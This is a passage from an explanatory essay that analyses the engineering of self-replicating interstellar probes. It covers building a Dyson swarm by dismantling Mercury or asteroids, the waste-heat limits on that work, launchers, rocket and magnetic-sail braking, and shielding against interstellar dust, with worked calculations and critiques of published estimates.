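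Several such standards exist in nature. Atoms of the same kind emit light of the same wavelengths everywhere, so a factory can measure length by counting wavelengths of laser light. Pure aluminium always freezes at about 660 °C, which gives a fixed point for thermometers. Machinists can also make flat plates without a flat reference, by working three rough plates against each other in alternating pairs. This works because only flat surfaces fit together in every pairing. Crude tools can therefore make more accurate ones, as they did throughout the history of industry.

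Size is only part of quality, though. Marinko points out that a speck of oxide a micrometre across can start a crack in a steel bearing, even if the bearing has exactly the right shape. The factory would have to inspect the inside of its metal and test some parts until they broke, which takes more machines and time.

Kowald thinks designers would accept some decline, because fewer checks make replication faster and few people care what happens thousands of years later. That seems doubtful for designers who want to reach distant galaxies, but an actor racing to launch before a rival may also skip inspections whose benefits appear only after many copies.

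Those copies would also accumulate sooner than Kowald's model suggests, because it counts only one generation per star. At each stop the replicator has to build an industry before it can launch anything. Growing from 500 tonnes to a billion takes about 21 doublings, so the longest line of descent at a single star could use up nearly half of the 45 generations in Kowald's example. At a loss of 5 percent per copy, the last machines in that line would have about a third of the original's quality before the next probe left.

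## Power from dismantled asteroids or planets

One of the fission probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, travelling at half the speed of light, has as much kinetic energy as humanity now produces in about ten months. Launching many of them would require solar collectors in space, which Armstrong and Sandberg would build by taking Mercury apart. Sunlight there delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, nearly seven times as much as at Earth's distance, and there is no air to slow a launch. Electromagnetic tracks called mass drivers would throw rock off the planet without rockets. Factories would turn the rock into collectors, which would beam power back to Mercury to launch more rock.

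### From one square kilometre to a whole planet

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The table covers the energy from that square kilometre over five years, the time Armstrong and Sandberg allow to turn material into collectors and put them in orbit.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on 1 km² | 9 × 10⁹ watts |
| One third becomes usable power | 3 × 10⁹ watts |
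| One tenth of that lifts material | 3 × 10⁸ watts |
| Lifting takes 9 million joules per kilogram | 33 kilograms a second |
| Five years of lifting | 5.3 million tonnes |
| Half is fit for collectors | 2.6 million tonnes |
| Collectors weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre | 670 km² |

So each square kilometre of collectors provides the material for about 670 more. Six rounds would be enough to surround the Sun at Mercury's distance, which takes 4.2 × 10²² square metres. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own model, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass is removed in the last four years.

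The inputs don't need to be very accurate. If the collectors were half as efficient, each round would multiply the area by 335 instead of 670, which would add only about three and a half years. Starting with a tenth of a square kilometre would add less than two years.

The one-third efficiency is fairly ambitious because it has to cover both turning sunlight into power and beaming it back to Mercury. The energy budget looks reasonable. Lifting a kilogram uses 9 megajoules (million joules), which leaves 81 for digging, refining and losses. Breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 megajoules per kilogram in theory, according to *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, but real processes need much more. Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, gives 80 for crude aluminium production, and Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, estimates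 about 100 for molecular machines.

The assumption that half the planet is usable is more plausible for the core than for the surface. Mercury is about 70 percent metal, but most of its iron is far below the surface. Smith (2021), in *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, puts the crust at only 1 percent iron, but 7 percent aluminium, 10 percent magnesium and 29 percent silicon. The first collectors would therefore probably be aluminium mirrors. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that more material would be wasted at the start.

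Mercury is also hard to work on. Its surface reaches 430 °C by day and falls to −170 °C at night, according to DLR's *Small and full of extremes*, and a day lasts 176 Earth days. The European and Japanese BepiColombo mission was planned to take seven years to get there. Smith prefers Mars for these reasons, even though collectors there would need 23 times the area by Smith's estimate. That figure should be about 15, because Smith uses the length of the Martian year in Earth years, 1.88, as the planet's distance from the Sun in astronomical units. The larger area is still a big disadvantage for an industry whose growth depends on sunlight, while the difficulty of reaching Mercury matters mostly for the first shipments.

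### Five years is not the doubling time

The five years is the delay between lifting a load of rock and having a working collector. Jordan Stone, who has rebuilt the model, has described it as the swarm's doubling time, but growing from one square kilometre to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings, which would take 276 years at five years each.

A 670-fold increase is 9.4 doublings. If the new collectors arrive in five-year batches, the area doubles about every six and a half months on average. The formula for construction delays on Earth, which treats the work as continuous, gives eight and a half months. Either way, the swarm doubles faster than the first automated industry on Earth, which is estimated to take about a year. This growth rate is not a cautious estimate, even though five years is a cautious allowance for making a collector.

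The swarm grows so quickly in the model because only energy limits how much material it can process. One square kilometre of collectors powers the removal of about a million tonnes of rock a year, and the model doesn't account for first building mines, refineries or mass drivers.

Shubov's paper describes a factory on Mercury or elsewhere that makes most of its own machinery. It also collects figures for how long industrial machines take to produce their own weight in parts. A 25-tonne machine that makes steel pipe takes two days, and machines that make nuts take 10 to 26 days. Shubov estimates 12 to 20 days for the whole chain from raw metal to assembled machine.

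If all the machinery on Mercury could handle its own weight of material in 20 days, handling a million tonnes a year would require about 58,000 tonnes of machinery for every square kilometre of collectors. The collectors weigh only 3,900 tonnes per square kilometre. If the factories have to build this machinery too, each round multiplies the collector area by about 43 instead of 670. The doubling time rises to about a year, and the whole project takes about fifty years. If the machinery needed nine months to handle its own weight, about as long as Metzger and colleagues' lunar equipment needs to make a crude copy of itself, the project would take about 160 years.

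Shubov's figures cover shaping and assembly but not digging and smelting, so 20 days may be optimistic. But Mercury has useful supplies that the Moon lacks. Its soil contains 1 to 3 percent graphite, which can turn sulfide ores into iron and serve as electrodes for making aluminium. Its polar craters hold at least 9 billion tonnes of ice. Mirrors could heat potassium vapour to drive engines, so the factory wouldn't have to make solar cells.

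Shubov expects astronauts to run the factory, their number to nearly double each time the industry doubles, and the most complicated machines to keep coming from Earth for a long time. Full automation would remove the need for astronauts but not for the machines from Earth. Shubov's industry would reach 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ watts after 25 to 30 doublings, and a launch-scale swarm would need about 14 more. According to the abstract, about 50 doublings would lead to a Dyson swarm, but the stages in the text add up to between 55 and 63.

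Stone thinks building a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years. Stone got this range by trying out changes to Armstrong and Sandberg's model, such as mining asteroids, moving the collectors closer to the Sun, counting the energy used for refining and shortening the time to make a collector. Stone hasn't published the modified model and calls the range a subjective opinion. The fifty-year estimate above falls within the range, but with much slower machinery the project would take more than 60 years.

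Much faster machinery would instead have trouble getting rid of its heat. Without that limit, an industry that started at a million tonnes and doubled its mass every month would match Mercury's mass in about four years.

### Why Mercury would melt

Near the end of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the swarm would be sending a large share of the Sun's power to one small planet. Whatever part of that power turned into heat would have to leave as radiation from the surface. A hot surface radiates

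*P* = *σAT*⁴,

where *A* is its area, *T* is its temperature in kelvin and *σ* is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Mercury's surface is about 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres, so at 1,000 K (about 730 °C) it radiates about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts.

Taking Mercury completely apart requires 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to overcome its gravity. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* assumes disassembly would produce an equal amount of waste heat and examines how long the planet would need to radiate it away.

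| Surface temperature | What happens to materials | Heat radiated | Time to remove the planet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Aluminium has melted, steel glows | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ watts | 13,000 years |
| 2,000 K | Iron and most rock have melted | 6.8 × 10¹⁹ watts | 840 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock are close to boiling | 3.4 × 10²⁰ watts | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | Even tantalum hafnium carbide melts | 1.1 × 10²¹ watts | 53 years |

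Tantalum hafnium carbide has one of the highest melting points of any known material, so no solid machine could work at the bottom row's temperature. Even at that temperature, the job takes longer than Armstrong and Sandberg's 31 years.

The time is proportional to the waste heat, so more efficient machines would shorten it. Mass drivers that wasted only 1 percent as much energy as they put into lifting could finish in about 130 years at 1,000 K. But removing most of the planet in four years, as in the original plan, would take about 10²² watts of lifting power, and the surface would stay below 1,000 K only if the waste were under about 0.03 percent of that. Armstrong and Sandberg budget nine times as much energy for refining and losses as for lifting, and if all of it became heat on the surface, the time in the top row would rise to about 120,000 years. The objection seems to rule out their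 timetable for the whole planet, but not taking the planet apart more slowly.

Mirrors can't focus sunlight until it is more intense than it was at the Sun's surface, but this limit doesn't rule out the plan, which converts the light into usable power before sending it to Mercury. The conversion breaks no law of physics, though it wastes energy, most of it far from the planet.

The essay on high-temperature disassembly considers several ways around the heat problem:

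- Tungsten barges could launch material while floating on molten rock, with refrigerators cooling their machinery. But the equipment that receives power from space would have to work at the same temperatures, and it is hard to find a material that would still convert energy well.
- The planet's interior could absorb the heat. At full solar power, it would warm by more than one degree a second, and at lower power the heat would take far too long to spread downwards through the rock.
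- The swarm could simply boil Mercury away. All the Sun's power would heat the surface to 97,000 K, at which iron atoms move at an average of 6 kilometres a second, faster than the 4.3 needed to escape. This requires a finished swarm before it can supply the material for one, and something would have to catch the escaping atoms.
- Machines could throw rock a few hundred metres up, where a heavy satellite would scoop it up as it passed.

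The scoop is the most promising idea because it moves most of the heat into space. But each kilogram it caught would hit with about 9 megajoules of energy, enough to melt it several times over. The satellite would have to be much heavier than its load, and would need time to cool and a push before its next pass. The essay doesn't settle how large the satellite would have to be, and it describes most of the other ideas as unlikely to work.

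### Would smaller machines help?

*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* accepts that microscopic self-replicating robots might work but argues that they couldn't turn a planet into copies of themselves, as some writers imagine them doing. Each design needs particular elements in fairly fixed proportions, but the composition of planets and moons varies from place to place. A robot designed for the average composition of Mars might end up on a plain of almost pure silica. The robots would therefore have to ship materials around. Roads, trucks and factories would make this easier, but with those in place there would be little reason for the whole industry to be microscopic.

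They would also need energy. Rock can't serve as fuel because it is close to its lowest chemical energy. Sunlight is the only source the essay considers practical across the solar system. If breaking down rock takes 10 megajoules per kilogram, all the sunlight that falls on Mercury could break down about 2.4 metres of rock a year, averaged over the planet. Reaching the centre at that rate would take a million years, even with perfect efficiency and no energy spent on lifting. Mirrors or beamed power would speed this up but would bring back the heat problem. The essay concludes that building a Dyson swarm would take centuries at least, and probably many millennia.

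In the discussion, a reader replied that microscopic robots wouldn't have to do everything, because they could multiply first and then build larger machines that wouldn't need to copy themselves. The reader also thought clever engineering could find designs for many different mixes of elements. The author doubted that complex chemistry could work with little besides silicon and oxygen, but agreed that large machines would help and that waste heat was the biggest problem.

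The reply seems right about the robots, and it suggests copying speed matters less than people tend to think. Machines that could double in a day would still be limited by how fast energy arrives and heat escapes. But the million-year estimate is for dismantling a whole planet, and a first launch needs only a thin layer of the planet.

### How much material a first launch needs

One third of the sunlight at Mercury's distance is about 3,000 watts per square metre. A launch-scale swarm, which delivers 10²⁰ watts, therefore needs

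10²⁰ / 3,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁶ square metres

of collectors. At 3.92 kilograms per square metre, they weigh 1.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms. If half the raw material is usable, the builders have to process 2.6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, which is less than a millionth of Mercury. They could get it by removing a little over a metre of rock from the whole surface, or by using up one asteroid about 55 kilometres across, assuming a density of 3,000 kilograms per cubic metre.

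This swarm would cover less than a millionth of the sphere around the Sun, so it avoids some of the problems of a full swarm. *Ground to Dust (2025)* explains that collisions become harder to avoid as the number and area of the collectors grow, and a complete swarm needs enough collectors to cover the Sun in every direction. The effect on Earth would also be negligible. By contrast, the swarm in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025), which captures 4 percent of the Sun's power, must orbit at more than twice Earth's distance from the Sun to keep its solar cells cool and the warming on Earth below 3 °C. That swarm uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. At the same weight per watt, a launch-scale swarm would be about six times as heavy as the one calculated here.

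The collectors could also be much lighter than Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square metre is half of Mercury's mass divided by the area they wanted to cover, so it is the amount of material available rather than the amount a collector needs. That much iron would make a sheet half a millimetre thick, but they expect a real collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts.

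Sunlight sets a lower limit on a sheet's mass per square metre. At that limit, the pressure of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity, and any lighter sheet drifts away. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, put the limit at 0.8 grams per square metre. The table shows what that would mean for a launch-scale swarm if half of the asteroid is usable.

| Collector | Weight per square metre | Mass of the swarm | Asteroid needed |
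|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, 0.5 millimetres | 3.92 kilograms | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms | 55 kilometres across |
| Iron film, 0.001 millimetres, no struts | 7.9 grams | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ kilograms | 7 kilometres across |
| Lightest foil that stays in place | 0.8 grams | 2.7 × 10¹³ kilograms | 3 kilometres across |

Sandberg has since come to prefer foil of this kind, held up by sunlight instead of orbiting the Sun. A complete swarm would then need only the biggest asteroids, and Mercury would not have to be dismantled. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a full swarm built to Pinault and colleagues' minimum would have a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a tenth of the asteroid belt's. But the belt could supply a shell one millimetre thick only within about a quarter of Mercury's distance from the Sun, where the shell would reach 1,000 K, according to *Did WISE detect Dyson Spheres/Structures around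 Gaia-2MASS-selected stars? (2024)*.

Hovering foil may be difficult to control. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, shows with a simplified model that hovering swarms are generally unstable, but that a dense enough cloud could stabilise itself. A launch-scale swarm would be far too sparse for that, but it could use slightly heavier collectors in ordinary orbits.

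The swarm also needs equipment to turn the light into power, which adds to the weight of the foil. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the other half of Mercury for heat engines, solar cells and waste, which comes to about 1.3 grams per watt. Shubov lists designs for power stations in space at 11 to 30 grams per watt, most of them for nuclear reactors. If the launch-scale swarm needed 20 grams of engine per watt, the engines would weigh 15 times as much as even the thick iron collectors, and the asteroid would have to be about 140 kilometres across. Solar cells can be far lighter. Shubov mentions some that weigh about one gram for each watt they produce near Earth, but they are difficult to make and work badly when hot. Builders would have to choose between heavy engines that are easy to make and light cells that might require a factory like those that make computer chips.

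It is also better to keep a swarm close to the Sun. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres (2023)* finds that a small, hot swarm makes the best use of limited material, and that adding more mass after that brings very little benefit. At half Mercury's distance from the Sun, a swarm would need only a quarter of the area it needs at Mercury's distance to collect the same power, if the equipment could withstand the heat.

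### Getting the material from an asteroid

Material can leave an asteroid easily. On a body 55 kilometres across, the escape speed is about 35 metres a second, roughly the speed of a car on a motorway. Moving material from the main belt to Mercury's distance from the Sun is harder. The material first has to lose about 9 kilometres a second of its speed around the Sun, which takes more energy per kilogram than lifting material off Mercury, and then it has to slow down again when it arrives.

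Thin collectors could avoid this problem by acting as solar sails and spiralling inwards. Half-millimetre iron is much too heavy for that. If thick collectors stayed in the belt, they would receive about one fiftieth as much sunlight as they would at Mercury, and the builders would need an asteroid about 200 kilometres across. This is a strong reason to make the collectors thin before turning to the belt.

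The near-Earth asteroid Eros has a mass of 6.7 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, according to *Design Limits on Large Space Stations (2024)*, so it would provide only a small part of a launch-scale swarm made from thick iron. If the swarm were made from film a thousandth of a millimetre thick, half of Eros would be enough even at Earth's distance from the Sun, and nearly half of that material would be left over for struts and engines.

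Using an asteroid doesn't by itself solve the heat problem, although people often suggest asteroids for that reason. Refining 2.6 × 10¹⁷ kilograms at 81 megajoules per kilogram releases about 2 × 10²⁵ joules. A 55-kilometre asteroid is so small that radiating all of this heat from its bare surface at 1,000 K would take about 1,200 years. Factories floating beside it could finish in a year with about 6 × 10¹² square metres of radiator at the same temperature. That is hundreds of times the asteroid's surface area but less than a five-thousandth of the swarm's, so the radiators would be a minor addition to the project.

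Mercury can radiate the same heat from its surface, without any radiators. Removing a small fraction *α* of a planet takes about 5*α*/3 of the energy needed to overcome gravity for the whole planet. For the launch-scale swarm, this comes to 2.4 × 10²⁴ joules. A surface at 1,000 K would radiate an equal amount of waste heat in about a week. If all the refining also took place on the surface, with the full 90 megajoules per kilogram turning into heat, radiating the total would take two months. At a more practical 600 K (about 330 °C), this would rise to roughly two years, allowing for the heat that Mercury already receives from the Sun.

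These times assume that the work is spread over the whole planet, and heavy heat engines would lengthen them about sixteenfold. In that case the builders could refine the material in orbit, so that most of the heat released at the surface came from lifting. This would cut the time at 600 K from about thirty years to about three. Heat is a serious obstacle to taking Mercury apart in 31 years, but it need not delay a first launch for long. Building enough machinery is likely to take longer, since growing from one square kilometre of collectors to a launch-scale swarm requires 35 of the 55 doublings needed for a full swarm.

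## The probe and its launcher

Stopping the 1,000-tonne payload of Freitas's interstellar probe takes a 107,000-tonne vehicle, and the rocket needed to accelerate that vehicle brings the total to 10.7 million tonnes. Starting and stopping each multiply the mass by about a hundred. A launcher that stays at home, next to its power supply, doesn't have to accelerate its own fuel, which eliminates 99 percent of the ship's mass. The probe still has to carry its brakes, because nothing at the destination can stop it.

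### Guns and beams

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest launching the probe with a coilgun, which pulls it along a row of electromagnets, or with lasers or particle beams, which push it from behind. They assume that half of the launcher's energy becomes the probe's kinetic energy, although in theory a coilgun could come close to 100 percent.

A coilgun that accelerates a probe at 40,000 times Earth's gravity needs 35 million kilometres of track to reach 0.5*c*, nearly a quarter of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A beam needs no track, but a laser wastes energy while the probe is slow, because the reflected light keeps most of its energy. With a perfect mirror, about 10 percent of the light's energy goes into a probe that reaches 0.1*c*, compared with 42 percent at 0.5*c* and 67 percent at 0.8*c*. The assumed 50 percent is therefore too high for slow probes launched by laser.

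Bailer-Jones (2026) expects laser sails to carry only a few grams in *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*. That is reasonable for a laser of about 100 gigawatts, the size that most designs assume. A launch-scale swarm delivers 10²⁰ watts, a billion times as much. With 1 percent of that as laser light, a sail 11 kilometres across could bring a 1,640-tonne probe to 0.1*c* in a little over two hours. The sail would weigh about 34 tonnes if it were as light per square metre as the one tested in the laboratory in *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (Norder, Keşkekler and Norte, 2026). But it would have to withstand light more than thirty times as intense as in that test, and the tested sail was a few millimetres wide.

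### What it takes to stop

A rocket slows down by throwing mass forwards. If *u* is the speed of its exhaust as a fraction of *c*, the change in speed it can achieve is

*v* = *c* × tanh(*u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁)),

where *m*₀ is its mass before braking and *m*₁ is the mass that remains afterwards. At low speeds, tanh makes almost no difference; at high speeds, it keeps *v* below the speed of light. The mass needed at launch is therefore

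*m*₀ = *m*₁ × e^(artanh(*v*/*c*)/*u*).

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate *u* from *η*, the share of the fuel's mass that turns into energy, using *u* = √(2*η* − *η*²). Fusing deuterium with tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, converts 0.375 percent of the mass. Allowing for the 5 percent of the rocket that isn't fuel lowers this to 0.356 percent, which gives *u* = 0.0843. Stopping from 0.5*c* then requires a total mass 676 times that of the replicator, or about 20 kilograms for a 30-gram replicator. The table gives their results for all three types of rocket.

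| Speed | Antimatter (*u* = 0.567) | Fusion (*u* = 0.0843) | Fission (*u* = 0.0397) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 79 grams | 20 kilograms | 31 tonnes |
| 0.8*c* | 208 grams | 13.6 tonnes | 32 million tonnes |
| 0.99*c* | 3.2 kilograms | 1.3 billion tonnes | More than Jupiter |

They choose one speed for each rocket and round the masses up. The fission probe weighs 35 tonnes and travels at 0.5*c*, with 4.9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. The fusion probe weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 0.8*c*, with 9.0 × 10²⁰ joules. If half of the launcher's energy reaches the probe, a launch-scale swarm would need 10 seconds of its output to launch the fission probe and 18 seconds to launch the fusion probe.

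The antimatter probe weighs 5 kilograms and has 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy at 0.99*c*. Making its fuel would take another 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules if the process were perfectly efficient. Particle accelerators have made only billionths of a gram of antimatter, very inefficiently. If 0.025 percent of the energy went into antimatter, fuelling this probe would take as much energy as launching the fusion probe.

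The masses depend enormously on the exhaust velocity *u* because it is in the exponent. According to Bailer-Jones, Project Daedalus, the British design that Freitas started from, planned for a fusion exhaust of 0.033*c*. Sandberg later used 0.119*c*. For a 30-gram replicator at 0.8*c*, the first figure gives a probe of nearly 9 billion tonnes and the second one of 310 kilograms. Armstrong and Sandberg's 15 tonnes falls between them, but it is hard to have much confidence in it.

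Their choice of fusion fuel also looks like a mistake. Most of the energy from deuterium and tritium goes into neutrons, which a magnetic nozzle can't direct because they have no electric charge. Tritium also decays, with a half-life of 12 years. On a trip of 100 light-years at 0.8*c*, which takes 75 years by the probe's own clock, less than 2 percent would be left. Deuterium and helium-3, the fuel for Daedalus, would solve both problems and release about as much energy. Helium-3 is very rare on Earth, but the giant planets have plenty.

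The rocket also has to keep working as it shrinks. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that it gradually uses its own structure as propellant until only the replicator is left, so towards the end the engine would have to weigh a few grams. A fission reactor can't be that small because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of fuel. In one published design, an engine that uses fission fragments as exhaust weighs 110 tonnes. If the lightest working engine weighed 30 kilograms, every mass in the table would be about a thousand times larger, and making the replicator lighter than a few kilograms would hardly help.

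### Thirty grams or 500 tonnes

Armstrong and Sandberg base their estimate of 30 grams for a replicator on the weights of living things. A bacterium weighs less than a trillionth of a gram, the smallest seed a millionth of a gram and the smallest acorn one gram. They describe the acorn as a solar-powered machine that builds a giant factory for making more acorns. They allow thirty times the acorn's weight for a replicator with an AI and manipulator arms, perhaps with legs like a centipede's and roots that draw material from an asteroid.

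The probe's instructions would also fit, because DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, a billion times the 10¹² bits that Freitas and Gilbreath estimated for a lunar factory. But carrying out instructions is much harder than storing them, and an acorn doesn't have to make a furnace or a computer chip. Orchid seeds, the smallest of all, carry so little food that they depend on a fungus to feed them when they sprout. The comparison with seeds supports the idea that something very light can grow into something big, but the 30-gram figure is a guess.

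The 500-tonne limit is based on a list of equipment and is roughly the mass that Freitas's ship lowers to the surface of a moon: the 443-tonne seed, some repair robots and most of a 412-megawatt power supply. Refining equipment makes up 111 tonnes of the seed, and two small balloon factories for collecting fuel from a giant planet's atmosphere make up 54. Freitas and Merkle point out that this analysis ignored nanotechnology, so a later design could well be lighter.

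The seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory, and the factory takes another 500 to build its first ship, so replication takes 1,000 years rather than the 500 that Armstrong and Sandberg give for this design. The seed's mass doubles about every 52 years, far more slowly than the automated industries considered so far. Fuel is another reason replication is slow, because about 21 full-size balloon factories need 500 years to fill one ship. A colony that built a fixed launcher would need fuel only for braking, which the same factories could collect in about five years.

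At the same speed, the 500-tonne version needs about 17 million times as much energy as the 30-gram one. But the mass of the rocket grows exponentially with speed, so travelling more slowly saves a great deal of energy. The table shows this for a 500-tonne replicator with Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, again assuming a 50 percent efficient launcher.

| Speed | Mass at launch | Kinetic energy | Output of a launch-scale swarm | Time to the nearest star |
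|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 1,640 tonnes | 7.4 × 10²⁰ joules | 15 seconds | 42 years |
| 0.2*c* | 5,500 tonnes | 1.0 × 10²² joules | 3.4 minutes | 21 years |
| 0.3*c* | 19,700 tonnes | 8.5 × 10²² joules | 28 minutes | 14 years |
| 0.5*c* | 340,000 tonnes | 4.7 × 10²⁴ joules | 26 hours | 8.4 years |
| 0.8*c* | 230 million tonnes | 1.4 × 10²⁸ joules | 8.7 years | 5.3 years |

Launching the 500-tonne replicator at 0.1*c* takes slightly less energy than launching the 30-gram one at 0.8*c*. A one-tonne replicator at 0.4*c* would need only a little more than either. An actor that never got its replicator below 500 tonnes could therefore still launch it with the same swarm, but a rival's lighter replicator could overtake it.

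With the Daedalus exhaust speed, the probe in the first row would weigh about 10,500 tonnes instead of 1,640, and the swarm would need a minute and a half to supply the energy. So pessimistic assumptions about fusion weaken the case for a slow, heavy probe much less than the case for a light, fast one.

### Dust

Space between the stars contains about one atom per cubic centimetre and a little dust. At these speeds even a speck is dangerous. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the same as a grenade. The heaviest grain it can survive then has a mass of

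*m* = 800,000 joules / ((*γ* − 1)*c*²),

where *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 0.5*c*, *γ* is 1.155 and the limit is 6 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms, a grain about 35 micrometres across. At 0.99*c*, it is forty times lighter. Most interstellar grains are less than a micrometre across, but Sandberg notes some evidence that there are more large ones than astronomers used to think.

Armstrong and Sandberg make collisions rarer by shaping the probe like a needle, with a frontal area of one square centimetre. Using Sandberg's figure for the density of dust, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ kilograms of it would hit that area on the way to the nearest star. This is less than half the mass of the lightest grain that would destroy the probe at 0.5*c*. Even if all the dust came in grains of that mass, about 65 percent of probes would get through.

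A needle with a cross-section of one square centimetre would be absurdly long, though. Thirty-five tonnes of uranium would stretch for 18 kilometres, and the fusion probe for hundreds. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probe would unfold before braking but don't discuss its length.

A thicker probe with a shield seems much more practical. With a front of one square metre, the 35-tonne fission probe could be less than two metres long. If all the energy of the dust hitting it at 0.5*c* went into breaking chemical bonds, the dust would remove a little over two centimetres of graphite. Hydrogen nuclei from the gas would reach deeper, because at that speed they have about as much energy as the proton beams that hospitals use to treat tumours. Fifteen centimetres of graphite should stop nearly all of them and would weigh about 330 kilograms, less than 1 percent of the probe. The probe would have to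 drop this shield before braking, because each kilogram still on board at the end would add about a thousand tonnes to the fission rocket. At 0.8*c*, the graphite would have to be close to a metre thick.

*Science from the In Situ Exploration of the Proxima Centauri System* (2026) cites an estimate that dust would wear away about half a millimetre of a probe travelling to the nearest star at near-relativistic speed. At 0.2*c*, a thin disc flying edge-on would be hit every 3.2 seconds, with about 0.04 joules per impact. *Beyond Beryllium* (2026) calculates that every square centimetre of a Daedalus-type shield would meet 5.6 × 10¹⁸ gas particles on the way to Barnard's Star. For slower probes, travelling at 0.05 to 0.1*c*, Bailer-Jones's simulations indicate that about a centimetre of graphite or quartz should protect against all but the largest grains, but nobody has tested dust impacts at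 those speeds.

### Heat and spare probes

The gas also heats the front of the probe. Sandberg gives the power per square metre as

*I* = *γ*(*γ* − 1)*ρc*²*v*,

where *ρ* is the density of the gas, about 10⁻²¹ kilograms per cubic metre. This comes to 2,400 watts at 0.5*c*, less than twice the sunlight that reaches Earth, and 24,000 at 0.8*c*. If only the front surface radiated the heat away, it would reach about 450 K (180 °C) at 0.5*c* and 810 K (530 °C) at 0.8*c*. A long probe stays cooler because its sides radiate too.

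*Analytical Scaling of Relativistic Drag in the Interstellar Medium* (Gangwar, 2026) finds that interstellar gas would barely slow a heavy probe, but concludes that no material could survive the heating near the speed of light without active protection. The paper reports 36 megawatts of heating at 0.99*c* for a sphere 20 metres across, but that is the figure for 0.9*c*. Its formula gives about 460 megawatts at 0.99*c*. Even that would heat the front to only about 2,250 K (roughly 2,000 °C), well below the temperature at which graphite or tungsten fails. The warning about heat therefore seems too strong, although the particles would still damage the material.

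Whatever the shield, some probes will be lost, so the launcher has to send spares. If dangerous grains have a number density *n* along a route of length *L*, and the probe's front has area *A*, one probe survives on average for every

*R* = e^(*nAL*)

launched. The exponent is the expected number of fatal hits. If it is 0.1, nearly every probe arrives. At 3 it takes 20 probes to expect one survivor, and at 10 it takes 22,000. Sandberg concludes that a route is usually either safe enough for a few large probes or so dangerous that only swarms of tiny ones make sense.

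For the most distant galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one probe is expected to survive for every 30.7 launched (*R* = 30.7), so they launch 40 "to guarantee that one arrives". If losses are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is only 73 percent, and raising it to 99 percent would take about 140 probes. This matters less for nearby stars, because the swarm could launch a second probe in seconds.

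### Stopping without fuel

A probe could also brake with a magnetic sail, a huge loop of superconducting wire. The loop's magnetic field turns back charged particles in the gas the probe flies through, and each particle takes away some of the probe's momentum. Armstrong and Sandberg mention this option but leave it out to keep their estimates conservative.

The field must be strong enough to turn a proton around before it passes through the loop. *Universal scaling relation for magnetic sails* (Gros, 2017) shows that the required current depends on the probe's speed but not on the size of the loop. The minimum is roughly 2.5 million amperes times *v*/*c*, or 250,000 amperes at 0.1*c*. In simulations of the best design, 8 percent of the loop's area is effective at first, and this share grows as the probe slows down.

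Gros calculates that the loop would need a radius of 1,600 kilometres for a 58-year trip to the nearest star at 0.1*c*. The whole craft would weigh 1,500 tonnes, with about half of that available for the payload and the cables that attach it. A 100-year trip would reduce the radius to 430 kilometres and the total mass to 400 tonnes.

At 0.1*c* the sail is about as good as Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket, and at higher speeds it should be far better, because its mass grows roughly with the square of the speed while a rocket's grows exponentially. Extending Gros's formulas to 0.5*c* suggests that a 3,000-tonne sail could slow a 500-tonne replicator over the last 1.4 light-years. The total launch mass would be about 3,500 tonnes, compared with 340,000 tonnes for the fusion rocket. The trip would take around 20 years instead of eight because the sail brakes gradually. The probe would still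 be moving at about 500 kilometres a second when it arrived, so it would need another way to lose the remaining speed.

An electric sail could slow the probe by repelling charged particles with long, positively charged wires, and it works best at lower speeds. In *Combining Magnetic and Electric Sails for Interstellar Deceleration*, Perakis and Hein (2016) find that an 8.25-tonne craft using a magnetic sail and then an electric one could stop from 0.05*c* in 29 years, compared with 40 for a magnetic sail alone and 35 for an electric one. These times may be optimistic, because Gros later found that an earlier study had overstated the effective area of a magnetic sail about fourfold.

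Magnetic sails are no use for very light craft, because at 0.1*c*, 30 grams of Gros's wire would be only about 40 centimetres long. The density of the interstellar gas also varies. Gros expects around 0.1 charged particles per cubic centimetre within about 15 light-years of the Sun, but beyond that there are large regions with only a twentieth as many, where the same sail would take twenty times the distance to stop. *Propellantless space exploration* (2025) describes variants that inject plasma to spread out the magnetic field, so the loop can be smaller.

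### What has been built

By late 2026, nobody had built a launcher or a braking system that would work at even 1 percent of the speed of light. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, travels at 17 kilometres a second, or about 0.006 percent of the speed of light.

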